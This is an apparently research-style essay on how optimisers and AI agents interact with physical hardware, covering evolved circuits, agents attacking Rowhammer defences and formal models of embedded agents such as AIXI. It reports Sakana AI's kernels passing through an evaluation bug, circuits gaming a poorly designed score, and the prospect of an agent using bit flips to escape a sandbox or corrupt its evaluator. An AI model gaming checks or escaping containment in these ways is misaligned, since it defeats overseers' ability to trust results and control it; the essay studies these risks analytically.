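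The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), which is sympathetic to verification, states that proofs connect a program to its specification but don't connect the specification to the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic, supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other AI safety work. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the physical world anyone can model well enough, and how soon.

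Goldhaber and Omohundro's post suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. As a test, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 in the discussion of the post that nobody would have a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Hatfield-Dodds loses if such locks exist by then and experts have tried and failed to pick one by the end of 2027. The person who accepted the bet later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started. Even a successful proof would depend on how the designers defined picking. One commenter asked whether the proof would cover an electronic key that could adjust its own shape and sense the pressure inside the lock.

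## Search algorithms and AI systems whose outputs reached hardware

Anyone applying Berger and Naseredini's theorem must state how far a memory access can reach, and anyone writing a hardware-software contract must list everything that leaks. People base these on the effects they know about, but an optimiser, a procedure that tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score well, may find others. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments with electronic circuits, published in 1996 and 2002, while the evidence from AI agents is newer and less direct.

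### Thompson's tone detector

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to configure an FPGA. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidates, then makes the next generation by copying, combining and randomly altering the better ones. Researchers often score candidates in a simulator, but Thompson loaded each one onto a real chip and measured what it did.

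The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz square wave from a 10-kilohertz one by settling its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. The search could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, where each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds. The waves repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond, at least 20,000 times as long. According to Thompson, many people thought the task impossible.

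It takes 1,800 bits to configure 100 cells, so there were about 10^542 possible configurations. With 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, the search made about 250,000 tests. In each test, the chip received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and the score was

score = | k₁V₁ − k₂V₁₀ | / 10

where V₁ and V₁₀ are the total output voltages measured during the 1-kilohertz and 10-kilohertz bursts. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero.

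The search could progress only if small improvements raised a circuit's score slightly. Earlier attempts failed because their scores depended only on whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1. In the successful run, the best circuit of the first generation output a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

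The finished circuit was full of feedback loops, which digital design rules exclude. Halfway through the search, the outputs included waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The gates of an FPGA are small groups of transistors that amplify voltages, and they behave digitally only when connected in certain ways. The score did not require digital behavior, so the search used the transistors without restricting them to it.

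To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that mattered. Several had no wired path to the circuit's output, so according to a circuit diagram they could not have affected it. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson held that output constant. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. FPGAhammer later used shared power wiring to cause faults in another user's circuit.

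The circuit also depended on the conditions during the search. It worked across the 10-degree range that the chip had gone through, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population was nearly perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson expected similar trouble on a second chip, since no two chips have exactly the same delays, but this experiment used only one.

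### The evolved radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe a similar experiment with ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The aim was to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without capacitors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded.

Some of the other circuits scored well without being oscillators. Networks of transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so Layzell had given the search a starting point by rewarding any strong output, even noise. The rest of the score depended on how steady the frequency was and how close it came to the target, measured over just 2 milliseconds. Computers in the laboratory gave off radio waves that stayed steady for that long, and some circuits got high scores by picking up and amplifying these waves.

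Nobody had supplied the aerial that a radio needs, so the circuits used the metal tracks on the printed circuit board, connected to an open switch, as one. The circuits were so sensitive that the output voltage of many non-oscillating ones rose when someone's hand came near.

Other circuits relied on equipment in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory filtered its power supply. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. When the researchers simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, the simulated versions didn't oscillate.

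Bird and Layzell argue that a search in a simulator could never have produced the radio. Someone who writes a simulator has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit, and nobody would have included the computers on the next desk. In their view, a search can find a new kind of sensor only if it tests physical devices whose components have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of stimulus.

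### Selection without a model of the hardware

Neither search contained any description of radio waves, power wiring or transistors. A candidate that benefited from one of these effects scored higher, so the algorithm kept it. An optimiser can therefore use a physical effect without representing it, and without anyone having thought of it. This means that whether an agent could find an effect doesn't depend entirely on what the agent knows.

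The experiments provide very little evidence about whether an agent would tamper with its hardware. A genetic algorithm has no plan and no goal concerning the chip, and its circuits did nothing beyond what the score rewarded. The circuits also didn't damage anything. Thompson's chip was designed so that no configuration could harm it, which is one reason the search could run unattended for weeks.

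The conditions were also unusually favourable, because both searches tested their candidates on real hardware, got a graded measurement each time, and could change the circuit itself. Most AI training works differently. Engineers training a neural network to predict text, for example, calculate each adjustment from a formula that assumes correct arithmetic, so an effect missing from the formula can't guide the adjustment. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a reward, is closer to Thompson's method because the reward can result from effects nobody modelled. Even then, training could reinforce a hardware effect only if the agent's actions produced it often enough and it changed the reward.

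### AI agents against Rowhammer defences

Unlike genetic algorithms, language-model agents can draw on published research. Memory manufacturers count on keeping their Rowhammer defences secret to make attacks harder. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy would still hinder such agents.

The Microsoft researchers presented the study at DRAMSec, a workshop on memory security, in June 2026. They gave agents seven Rowhammer defences and three possible goals. The first was to find a trace, or sequence of memory accesses, that causes bit flips. The others were to trigger as many of the defence's protective refreshes as possible and to stall the memory controller for as long as possible. Achieving either of the last two goals slows the computer down without corrupting anything. The agents achieved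 the goals whether they had full, partial or no knowledge of the design. Saroiu and colleagues concluded that secrecy "should not be counted as a defense layer".

All seven defences were underprovisioned, so they had too few resources to stop every attack. A successful attack therefore existed in each case, and the study measured whether agents could find it. This was a sensible way to test the value of secrecy, but it can't show that agents would defeat a defence with adequate resources. The tests probably used simulated memory, because the agents' task was to produce traces and researchers can't normally choose how well a commercial chip is protected. If so, the tests left out much of what makes a real attack difficult, such as the operating system, the caches and the variation between modules.

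The researchers also set the goals, so the agents knew what they were looking for. The study is evidence that AI agents can work out how to exploit a known effect against an unfamiliar design. The tests don't show whether an agent would come across Rowhammer while doing some other job.

Automated searches can also find attacks without AI. *AutoPRAC* (Qu and Saileshwar, 2026) used model checkers to find attacks on defences based on PRAC, a scheme in which memory counts the activations of every row. A model checker explores the states that a formal model can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. It can be more thorough than a person, but it can't discover a physical effect that the model leaves out. Thompson's search could find such effects because it needed no model, but it tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

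Agents have also begun to work on voltage faults in real hardware. In a session hosted by Cyberedio, two Keysight researchers use precisely timed voltage faults on a commercial neural processor to make a vision system fail to detect objects. They also ask whether a language-model agent can take over the slow search for faults that work.

### AI systems with permission to change hardware

An AI system can affect the hardware it runs on without exploiting any flaw, because companies use AI to design chips and to write the low-level programs that run on them. Companies then use some of these chips to train or run later AI systems.

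Google's AlphaChip, which Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, places the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. It learned this through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on estimates of wire length and crowding. Google has used its layouts in several generations of TPUs, the company's own AI accelerators. Other researchers have disputed how much better the layouts are than those from older software, but the dispute isn't about safety. AlphaChip moves blocks around without changing what they compute, and the usual design tools then check the layout's timing and other physical properties.

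AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has more influence over the computation itself. It is an evolutionary search like Thompson's, but language models propose the changes and the candidates are programs. One of its proposals removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. Google's chip designers confirmed that the altered circuit was still correct before accepting it. Ordinary design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so the practical gain was small.

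AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel (a short program that carries out one operation on an accelerator) used to train Google's Gemini models. The new version was 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. Gemini models proposed the changes, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own successors. AlphaEvolve also rewrote compiled code for a widely used GPU kernel. Google tested the new code against the original on random inputs throughout the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

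These checks compare a kernel's output with the original's, so they will probably catch a wrong product. But a kernel could return the right product and still leak information through its timing or disturb memory that the comparison doesn't read. The published accounts of AlphaEvolve report no such case. Searching for fast kernels resembles Thompson's experiment in that the score is a physical measurement, the time a real chip takes. The important difference is that the candidates are programs, so they can have only the effects that software on the chip can cause.

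In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels, some of them supposedly 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals. Outside users soon found that some of the results were wrong. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling bug in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness test. The hardware itself worked properly.

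Writers on AI safety have raised a related worry that a search over candidate programs or plans could select one that corrupts its own evaluator through a physical fault, because that candidate would appear to have the best score. None of the experiments described here produced such a case. The evolved radios exploited a poorly designed score, but the equipment that calculated it worked correctly.

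### How practical is Rowhammer?

Some people who have built secure systems think discussions of AI risk greatly overstate the threat from Rowhammer. They point out that an attacker needs to know the target's exact memory and software, which bit to flip, and where it is stored. The target has to run the attacker's code, often for a long time without interruption, and must not crash when the wrong bits flip. Hardly any of these conditions hold for a machine that runs only fixed code from read-only memory, or for a system of three computers that vote on every result.

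Sceptics can also cite the lack of any confirmed attack outside the laboratory, which Antipov noted in October 2026, more than ten years after researchers published the first systematic study. Criminals still rely on simpler methods, such as tricking people into installing malicious software.

Surveys of ordinary computers also give the sceptics some support. *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026), a large-scale study of how common Rowhammer is, found bit flips in only 12.5% of its datasets, far below the success rates of laboratory attacks such as Blacksmith. Much of the difference probably comes from the effort that specialists put into each attack. Heckel and colleagues think that solving any one of several remaining technical problems could double the number of vulnerable systems. Even so, someone who ran today's automated tests on a random computer would most likely find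 no bit flips.

Attackers need exact knowledge, but they can obtain much of it by experiment. The Phoenix researchers did so for undocumented DDR5 defences, even though their attack had to track thousands of refresh operations precisely. This took experts a great deal of effort, but they will need less if agents can do more of the work, as the DRAMSec study suggests. An agent that runs code on the target also has an advantage over a distant attacker, because it can take measurements on the machine it is trying to affect.

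The other conditions depend on what the agent is allowed to do. A chatbot that only returns text doesn't choose which instructions its computer executes. A coding agent runs its own programs, sometimes for hours or days, but often in a sandbox on a different machine from the one that holds its weights. Flipping bits in that sandbox's memory wouldn't change the agent, but it could help the agent escape, as Seaborn and Dullien's 2015 attack escaped a sandbox in Chrome. GPUThor needed a few days at most, which weakens the objection about time.

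The lack of confirmed attacks is good evidence about what human criminals find worthwhile. They can usually choose among many targets and use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. An agent would have the same reason to prefer an ordinary software bug if one were available. Hardware faults would become more attractive on a system whose software had been proved correct, where overseers would also be relying most heavily on the hardware. Google says it is an open question how well existing defences resist sophisticated attackers.

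## Formal models of an agent computed by its environment

An agent that tried to protect its own memory, or to avoid actions that might damage it, would need a way to represent that it runs on a physical machine. AIXI, the best-known mathematical theory of an ideal agent, has no direct way to do this. Other theories do, but they differ in how much of the machine they include. Most allow the world to change an agent's memory, code or actions, but treat the agent's thinking as having no physical effects of its own.

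### How AIXI chooses an action

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. At each step t, the agent sends an action a_t to its environment and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. Its overall prediction is the mixture

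ξ(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t)

Here e_1:t and a_1:t are the percepts and actions from step 1 to step t. Each ν is a possible environment, and ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) is the probability that it would produce those percepts if the agent took those actions. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν.

An environment whose program is 5 bits longer than another's starts with 1/32 of the other's weight. If the more complex environment assigns probability 1 to each observed percept and the simpler one assigns probability 1/2, their weights are equal after 5 steps. After 10 steps, the more complex environment has 32 times the weight of the simpler one.

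To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to some final step m and picks

argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_1:m ‖ a_1:m)

For each action it could take now, AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes it will then take the best next action, and repeats this up to step m. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as provably optimal for a very general class of environments and tasks, but notes a significant gap between the theory and today's AI. AIXI needs unlimited computation, for example. A version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but is still far too slow to build. AIXI's optimality also has limits. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AIXI whose initial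 weights strongly favour environments that permanently punish any departure from a fixed routine. It may never depart from the routine, and so never find out that the punishment isn't real.

### Where the formula assumes an untouchable agent

The double bar in ξ separates percepts on the left from actions on the right. The actions are given as inputs, so no program in the mixture has to model why the agent chose them. The repeated "max" builds in the assumption that AIXI will choose every future action by the same rule. The formula has no term for the chance that something else will determine the action.

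AIXI's formula also contains no processor, memory or clock. AIXI can consider environments that contain a computer, even one that overheats, but nothing that happens to that computer can alter the "max" that selects AIXI's actions. Like Alexei playing his video game, AIXI can lose, but its actions can't damage the process that chooses them.

Much practical AI research relies on similar assumptions. In *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, Miles (2021) lists the conditions under which reinforcement learning fully applies, including that nothing can destroy the agent or change its sensors and actuators, that other agents cannot see or change its learning algorithm, and that rewards arrive through an incorruptible channel. Miles's model puts each agent's sensors, actuators and "brain" inside the environment, where the agent, other agents or outside events can alter them.

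Standard methods failed to learn several small simulated tasks of this kind. An algorithm that Miles designed learned some of them, but only in ideal conditions. It accepted helpful changes to itself and avoided harmful ones. The model covers changes to an agent's code and body. Thinking has no physical effects in the model, because all agents act together at each tick of a shared clock.

### The anvil problem

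In the anvil problem, a robot is controlled by an on-board computer that runs a close approximation of AIXI. The robot might drop an anvil on this computer to see what happens, because none of its hypotheses directly includes the fact that a crushed computer can no longer choose actions.

Hutter doesn't expect AIXI to destroy its own hardware, since people believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies, yet mostly avoided killing themselves. Critics reply that people also feel pain, and that those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give a robot controlled by AIXI a signal similar to pain by lowering its reward whenever its sensors detect danger. AIXI could then learn to avoid danger without knowing that it has a body, but only for kinds of damage that give some warning first.

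Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), constructed games to show more precisely what AIXI lacks. In one, a robot running AIXItl has goods worth $1 and another agent has goods worth $100. The other agent will trade only if it can inspect the first eight registers of the robot's memory and find a simple program there that is certain to make the trade. The robot can get the information it needs by reading the other agent's code. But AIXItl controls only its output register and always runs the same program, so it never gets the $100 however often it plays, even though a short program written for the game wins easily.

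One reply was that the game tests the robot's wiring, since whoever builds the robot decides which registers its output can reach, and no amount of intelligence can make up for a bad choice. Soares agreed that different wiring might produce a robot that wins. But if AIXItl's output could overwrite its code, the robot might stop being AIXItl after the first step, in which case the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply to it.

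### Could AIXI learn that heat causes errors in its memory?

Critics also argued that AIXI couldn't understand interference with its own calculations, such as heat causing errors in its memory. A defender objected that AIXI can learn any computable physics from its percepts. The defender said it could see its robot body in a mirror and learn to simulate the robot in detail, including the hot memory chips, and so predict the errors.

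The defender eventually found the flaw in this argument. AIXI uses its simulation one step at a time. Within a step, the simulated physics carries an action's effects through the world and back to the robot's input wires. The formula itself then supplies the next action, whatever state the simulated chips are in. AIXI might therefore predict that the chips will contain errors, but it wouldn't conclude that the errors will change its decisions, so it would have no reason to prevent them.

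Another defence was that the mixture includes programs that stop responding to AIXI's actions after a certain time and let another process, a "successor", control the robot. These programs do represent a loss of control. But they are long, so they start with little weight, and the agent's percepts before the damage give it hardly any reason to favour them. The successor also can't be an exact copy of AIXI, because these programs are computable and AIXI isn't.

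Other learning agents share some of AIXI's difficulty. Any agent that learns by trial and error may destroy itself before it has learned enough, and no agent can do well in every world that contains irreversible traps. Starting with safe habits or a guardian would help AIXI as well as other learners.

### Memory the environment can alter

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring moved parts of the agent into the environment one at a time. The first of their two companion papers from 2012, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, moves only the agent's memory and leaves its code where the environment can't change it. At each step, the environment determines what the agent will remember at the next one.

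A memory is true if it has gained one action and one observation at every step and none of the earlier entries has changed. Otherwise it is counterfeit. An agent that follows a fixed rule can sometimes detect a counterfeit by checking whether the actions in its memory are the ones it would have taken given the observations recorded there. If its rule is to press the left button after a green light, and it remembers a green light followed by a press of the right button, something has altered the record. The agent can't detect a changed observation this way if the change wouldn't have affected any action.

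The environment can exploit this indefinitely by letting the memory grow by ten steps, deleting the last five, changing one of the remaining observations, and repeating. The agent always finds a record that fits its own behaviour, but after 1,000 steps it remembers only about 500.

A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but the environment could still replace the whole memory with a forgery of the right length. To do this, it would have to predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that some agents that maximise reward or the accuracy of their predictions eventually become so predictable that the environment can fool them any number of times. An agent that seeks knowledge keeps choosing actions whose results it can't foresee, so they think an environment could fool it only finitely often. They admit that this argument has a gap, because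 some systematic rewriting of the memory might produce a consistent forgery without predicting anything. An agent can encrypt its memory only if the environment lets it write there, so encryption isn't a general solution.

They also prove that random behaviour can beat any fixed rule. In their example, the environment gives the agent the same memory at the second and third steps and notes its action at the second. From the third step on, it pays a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something different and otherwise restores the same memory. An agent with a fixed rule always does the same thing when its memory is the same, so it never earns anything. An agent that chooses at random among n actions earns the reward in a share 1 − 1/n of the steps. (The paper gives the share as 1/n, which is correct only for two actions, but the theorem holds in either case.)

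An agent that knows its memory may be false has a harder problem, since it can't be sure what it has done or even how long it has been running. Orseau and Ring propose that it judge the probability of finding itself with a memory m by

P(m) = Σ w_q × γ_t / (Γ × |A|^t)

The sum covers every environment q, time t and sequence of t actions that would lead to m. Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, γ_t is a weight that favours earlier times, Γ is the total of those time weights, and |A|^t is the number of possible action sequences of length t.

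For a random-looking memory of L bits, the formula favours an environment that always writes that memory, whatever the agent does, over one that faithfully records the agent's actions. If the memory is a faithful record of L choices between two actions, only one of the 2^L possible action sequences would have produced it. A program for the environment that always writes the memory has to contain the L bits, so its weight is also about 2^(−L), but it can produce the memory at any time. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign such probabilities.

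This model covers changes to the agent's memory. These changes can depend on the agent's actions but not on how it computes them. The test for counterfeits relies on the agent's code being intact. If the environment could also change the code, the agent would no longer know which rule its earlier self had followed.

### Agents that share storage with the environment

The second paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, moves the rest of the agent into the environment in two stages. In the first, called space embedding, the environment contains the agent's code as well as its memory. At step t, the current program π_t proposes the next contents of the storage, π′_t. The environment takes this proposal into account and determines the actual contents, π_{t+1}. The agent and the environment can both use the shared storage, so they don't need separate channels for actions and observations.

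An agent computed by its environment can predict, for example, that its programmers will install better code next week, which AIXI can't do even in principle. But no agent can be the best, or even eventually do as well as the others, in every environment of this kind. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

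Space embedding covers any change to the agent's code or memory. It leaves out the physical effects of computation, because an imaginary machine outside the world, with unlimited computing power, runs the agent's program and returns the result instantly.

### Agents whose every computation the environment performs

The second stage, space-time embedding, gets rid of the outside machine. The environment runs the agent by its ordinary laws, just as physics runs a computer. The best agent is then

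π* = argmax_{π₁ ∈ Π^l} V(π₁)

V(π_1:t−1) = Σ_{π_t ∈ Π} ρ(π_t | π_1:t−1) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π₁ is the program that the designers install at the start, and Π^l is the set of programs no longer than l bits.
- π_t is what the agent's part of the world contains at step t, and Π is the set of all possible contents. After the first step, π_t may be longer than l bits and can even include the whole environment.
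- ρ(π_t | π_1:t−1) is the probability that the world produces the contents π_t, given everything that part of it contained before.
- u(π_1:t) is the utility of what has happened so far, a number between 0 and 1.
- γ_t is the importance of step t. All these weights add up to 1.
- V is the expected value of everything still to come.

AIXI's formula maximises at every future step, but Orseau and Ring's maximises only once, over the initial program π₁. They conclude that whoever writes π₁ makes the only real choice, and that even the programmers are part of the environment.

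One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours' states. The agent is a patch of cells containing a "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart's pattern survives. Patterns moving in from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to detect and avoid them.

The same example can show how the physical side effects of computation enter the formula. Suppose γ_t = 2^(−t), and that one initial program calculates so intensively that it has a 10% chance of ruining its own heart at each step. If the heart survives each step with probability s, the formula gives

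V(π₁) = s / (2(2 − s))

which is about 0.41 for s = 0.9. A program that calculates less and has only a 1% chance of ruining the heart scores 0.49, so it is the better agent by this measure. Neither program needs to contain any theory of heat, because ρ already includes it.

Space-time embedding models the physical side effects of computation. Orseau and Ring point out that an embedded agent affects its environment whenever it computes anything, even the consequences of its own actions. An agent that thinks about itself thus seems to face an endless regress. Their definition avoids the regress by scoring whole programs in the environment and choosing the best one, whether or not that program reasons about itself.

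### The objection that the model assumes too little

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. AIXI's definition specifies how an agent should learn and plan, whereas the space-time formula only defines the best program as the one that does best, leaving all the difficult questions to ρ. Orseau and Ring write that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", and concede that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

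One response is to add assumptions about how the world works. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) requires that the environment can carry out any computation and that every part of it changes according to the same local rule. The Game of Life meets both conditions. A cell's state after one step depends on 9 cells, itself and its eight neighbours. Its state after two steps depends on 25 cells, and its state after ten steps on 441.

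The agent is a region of this world with inputs, outputs and an internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the inputs are the only part of the surroundings that can influence the internal state over some number of steps, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that exchanges actions and observations with a separate environment. Under this condition, a dualistic model is correct even though the agent is physically part of its world.

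On a real computer, Rowhammer breaks the condition that the outside world affects an agent's internal state only through its inputs. If accesses to a nearby memory row can change the agent's weights, that row influences the internal state without being one of the agent's official inputs. The paper isn't about hardware faults, and its results on learning assume that the condition holds. Its general framework could represent the side effects of a computation, since the world performs every step, but the paper analyses only agents whose internal state is shielded from such effects except through their inputs.

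### Corrupted actions

Other researchers have kept AIXI and tried to repair it. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) discusses another of Soares's games, in which a box lets each agent take one prize. An agent could break the box open and take ten, but only after a very long calculation. If the box detects heat from such a calculation, it destroys all the prizes. Soares argued that AIXI can't handle this because it doesn't know that its thinking heats a machine. Wyeth finds the example weak, arguing that an approximation of AIXI can learn from experience that some calculations are followed by heat if it controls which ones it runs, and that the game is unfair if it doesn't.

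Samuel Alexander proposed the case of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A harder version has also been suggested, in which the calculation overheats the agent's own hardware and causes it to take actions it didn't choose.

AIXI fails here because its history records the action the robot carried out, not the one AIXI computed. Suppose the robot is in a radioactive room and AIXI computes "left", but a bit flip turns this into "right", and the robot moves right. The history now contains the action "right" followed by a movement to the right, which is unsurprising, so AIXI learns nothing about radiation. And because AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, it assumes that it will be in full control the next time.

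Wyeth and Hutter devised a modified version, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI. It ignores the actions in its record. Instead, it starts from its first percept and recalculates, step by step, what it would have chosen:

a*_t = AIXI(a*_1:t−1, e_1:t−1)

It then combines these intended actions with the percepts it received. In the example, the history now contains "left" followed by a movement to the right. The best explanation is an environment in which radiation reverses the robot's movements, and AIXI can learn about such environments.

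The exact result uses a function f, which gives the probability that corruption turns the intended action into each possible one. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_f be a larger environment that includes the agent's internal corruption, first applying f to each action it receives and then behaving like μ. Hardened AIXI with corrupted actions in μ achieves the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI with perfect control in μ_f.

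Hardened AIXI could solve the anvil problem with help from engineers, who would first interfere with the robot's computer in small, reversible ways. The agent would find that physical contact with a certain box distorts the effects of its choices, and could infer that crushing the box would distort them permanently. It would then avoid dropping the anvil on the box, even though it doesn't represent the box as the place where its choices are made.

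The repair works only if the agent's record of its percepts is accurate and the recalculation is correct, and a hardware fault could easily violate either condition. The model doesn't include bit flips that change the stored percepts or the program that does the recalculating. The function f can depend on past actions and percepts, so it can represent damage that follows from what the agent does, but not damage from how long or how intensively it thinks, because AIXI's thinking still takes place outside the world. The model therefore covers one result of physical side effects, a changed action, but not the computation that caused it.

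### Joint AIXI

AIXI's mixture predicts percepts but not actions. Wyeth and Hutter use the name joint AIXI for an agent that treats both as a single sequence and considers programs that generate all of it. Each program's weight depends on how well it predicted both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about what kind of world it is in.

Researchers had generally assumed that this approach fails, but without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter examined it in about the simplest environment possible, which copies the agent's action, 0 or 1, and returns it as the reward:

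e_t = a_t

A person would notice the pattern within a few steps, but there is an infinite sequence of actions for which the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct reward is below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many steps. If that number were 0.9, a hundred such steps would reduce the probability of the whole series of rewards to less than 0.00003, and this probability approaches zero as the sequence continues. With ordinary AIXI's mixture, the probability of the whole series always stays above a fixed positive value, because the copying environment has a definite weight from the start.

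The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every sequence of actions, but it doesn't show that Joint AIXI would fail in practice. The proof supposes that an adversary picks the troublesome sequence, which no program can generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence.

Normalising the mixture gives a positive result. Some of its programs may stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalising divides each probability by their sum, so 0.6 and 0.1 become about 0.86 and 0.14. The probability the mixture gives to the correct next percept then approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps running, including the copying one, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably doesn't extend to environments with randomness, but this is an open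 problem.

Joint AIXI can represent worlds in which something outside the agent determines its actions, so it could in principle predict that those actions will become erratic in a radioactive room. It has only a sequence of actions and percepts, and does not model the agent's code or the physical effects of running that code.

### Reflective oracles

Another problem with Joint AIXI is that no program in its mixture can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI, because they are all less powerful than AIXI itself. A reflective oracle removes this mismatch in power. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program can consult the same oracle.

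A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that call it without contradiction, because it answers at random when a program is exactly as likely to output 1 as 0. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then do the opposite. The oracle's random answers make the program output 1 half the time, which is consistent with those answers. An AIXI agent with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself.

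Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Some reflective oracles can also be approximated by a program whose answers improve the longer it runs. But the theory still assumes agents have unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat an agent that repeatedly improves itself.

In July 2025, Wyeth combined reflective oracles with joint prediction in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. It predicts its own future actions and plans only the current one, so it doesn't assume that it will stay in control. Its estimate of each action's value approaches the true value, with future corruption taken into account, without the agent recalculating its past actions. This holds if the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption are all computable with the oracle, and if the corruption always leaves every action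 at least some fixed positive probability.

The two repaired agents behave differently if something always swaps "left" and "right". Hardened AIXI would learn to choose "left" in order to go right, while the self-reflective agent keeps choosing the action it wants carried out. Wyeth thinks the second behavior is reasonable, because a decision theory is supposed to determine which action to take when the agent has control.

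An agent that doubts its own future behaviour can also be too cautious. In one example, an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island. Its best plan is to swim there, but if it isn't sure it will swim once it is in the water, it may stay on the shore and never find out. Planning every step in advance would fix this but would bring back the assumption of full control. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later noted that the proof is broken and that the theorem is probably false as stated.

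Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to study a different aspect of embeddedness. Their agents also predict their own actions, so they can reason that similar agents will act similarly. This may lead two copies of an agent to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The theory deliberately excludes changes to an agent's policy made by the agent or its environment, so it doesn't cover changes to code or the physical side effects of computation. Wyeth's agent can learn to expect corrupted actions, whether radiation or heat causes them, but the model doesn't include any heat from the oracle's own calculations.

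### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, proposed in 2021, departs further from AIXI, so Wyeth and Hutter leave it outside the scope of their paper. Kosoy's theory builds on a method of reasoning with sets of probability distributions, meant for worlds too complicated for any single hypothesis to describe exactly. Its hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of computations, and it specifies which computations a given physical world is running.

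The agent's own program is one of these computations, with no special position outside the world. A hypothesis can therefore include the possibility that a physical event, such as a falling anvil, will stop the program from running. The theory can also represent a computation's side effects, but only if the hypothesis about physics already includes them. As with ρ in Orseau and Ring's formula, someone would still have to supply the physics of the memory chip.

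## Whether an agent would choose to change itself

An agent that understands its own hardware could work out which of its actions would alter its memory, code or sensors. Whether it would take those actions depends on how it evaluates the results. In the models below, one term in the agent's formula can determine whether it keeps its original goal, replaces it or damages itself by accident.

### The delusion box

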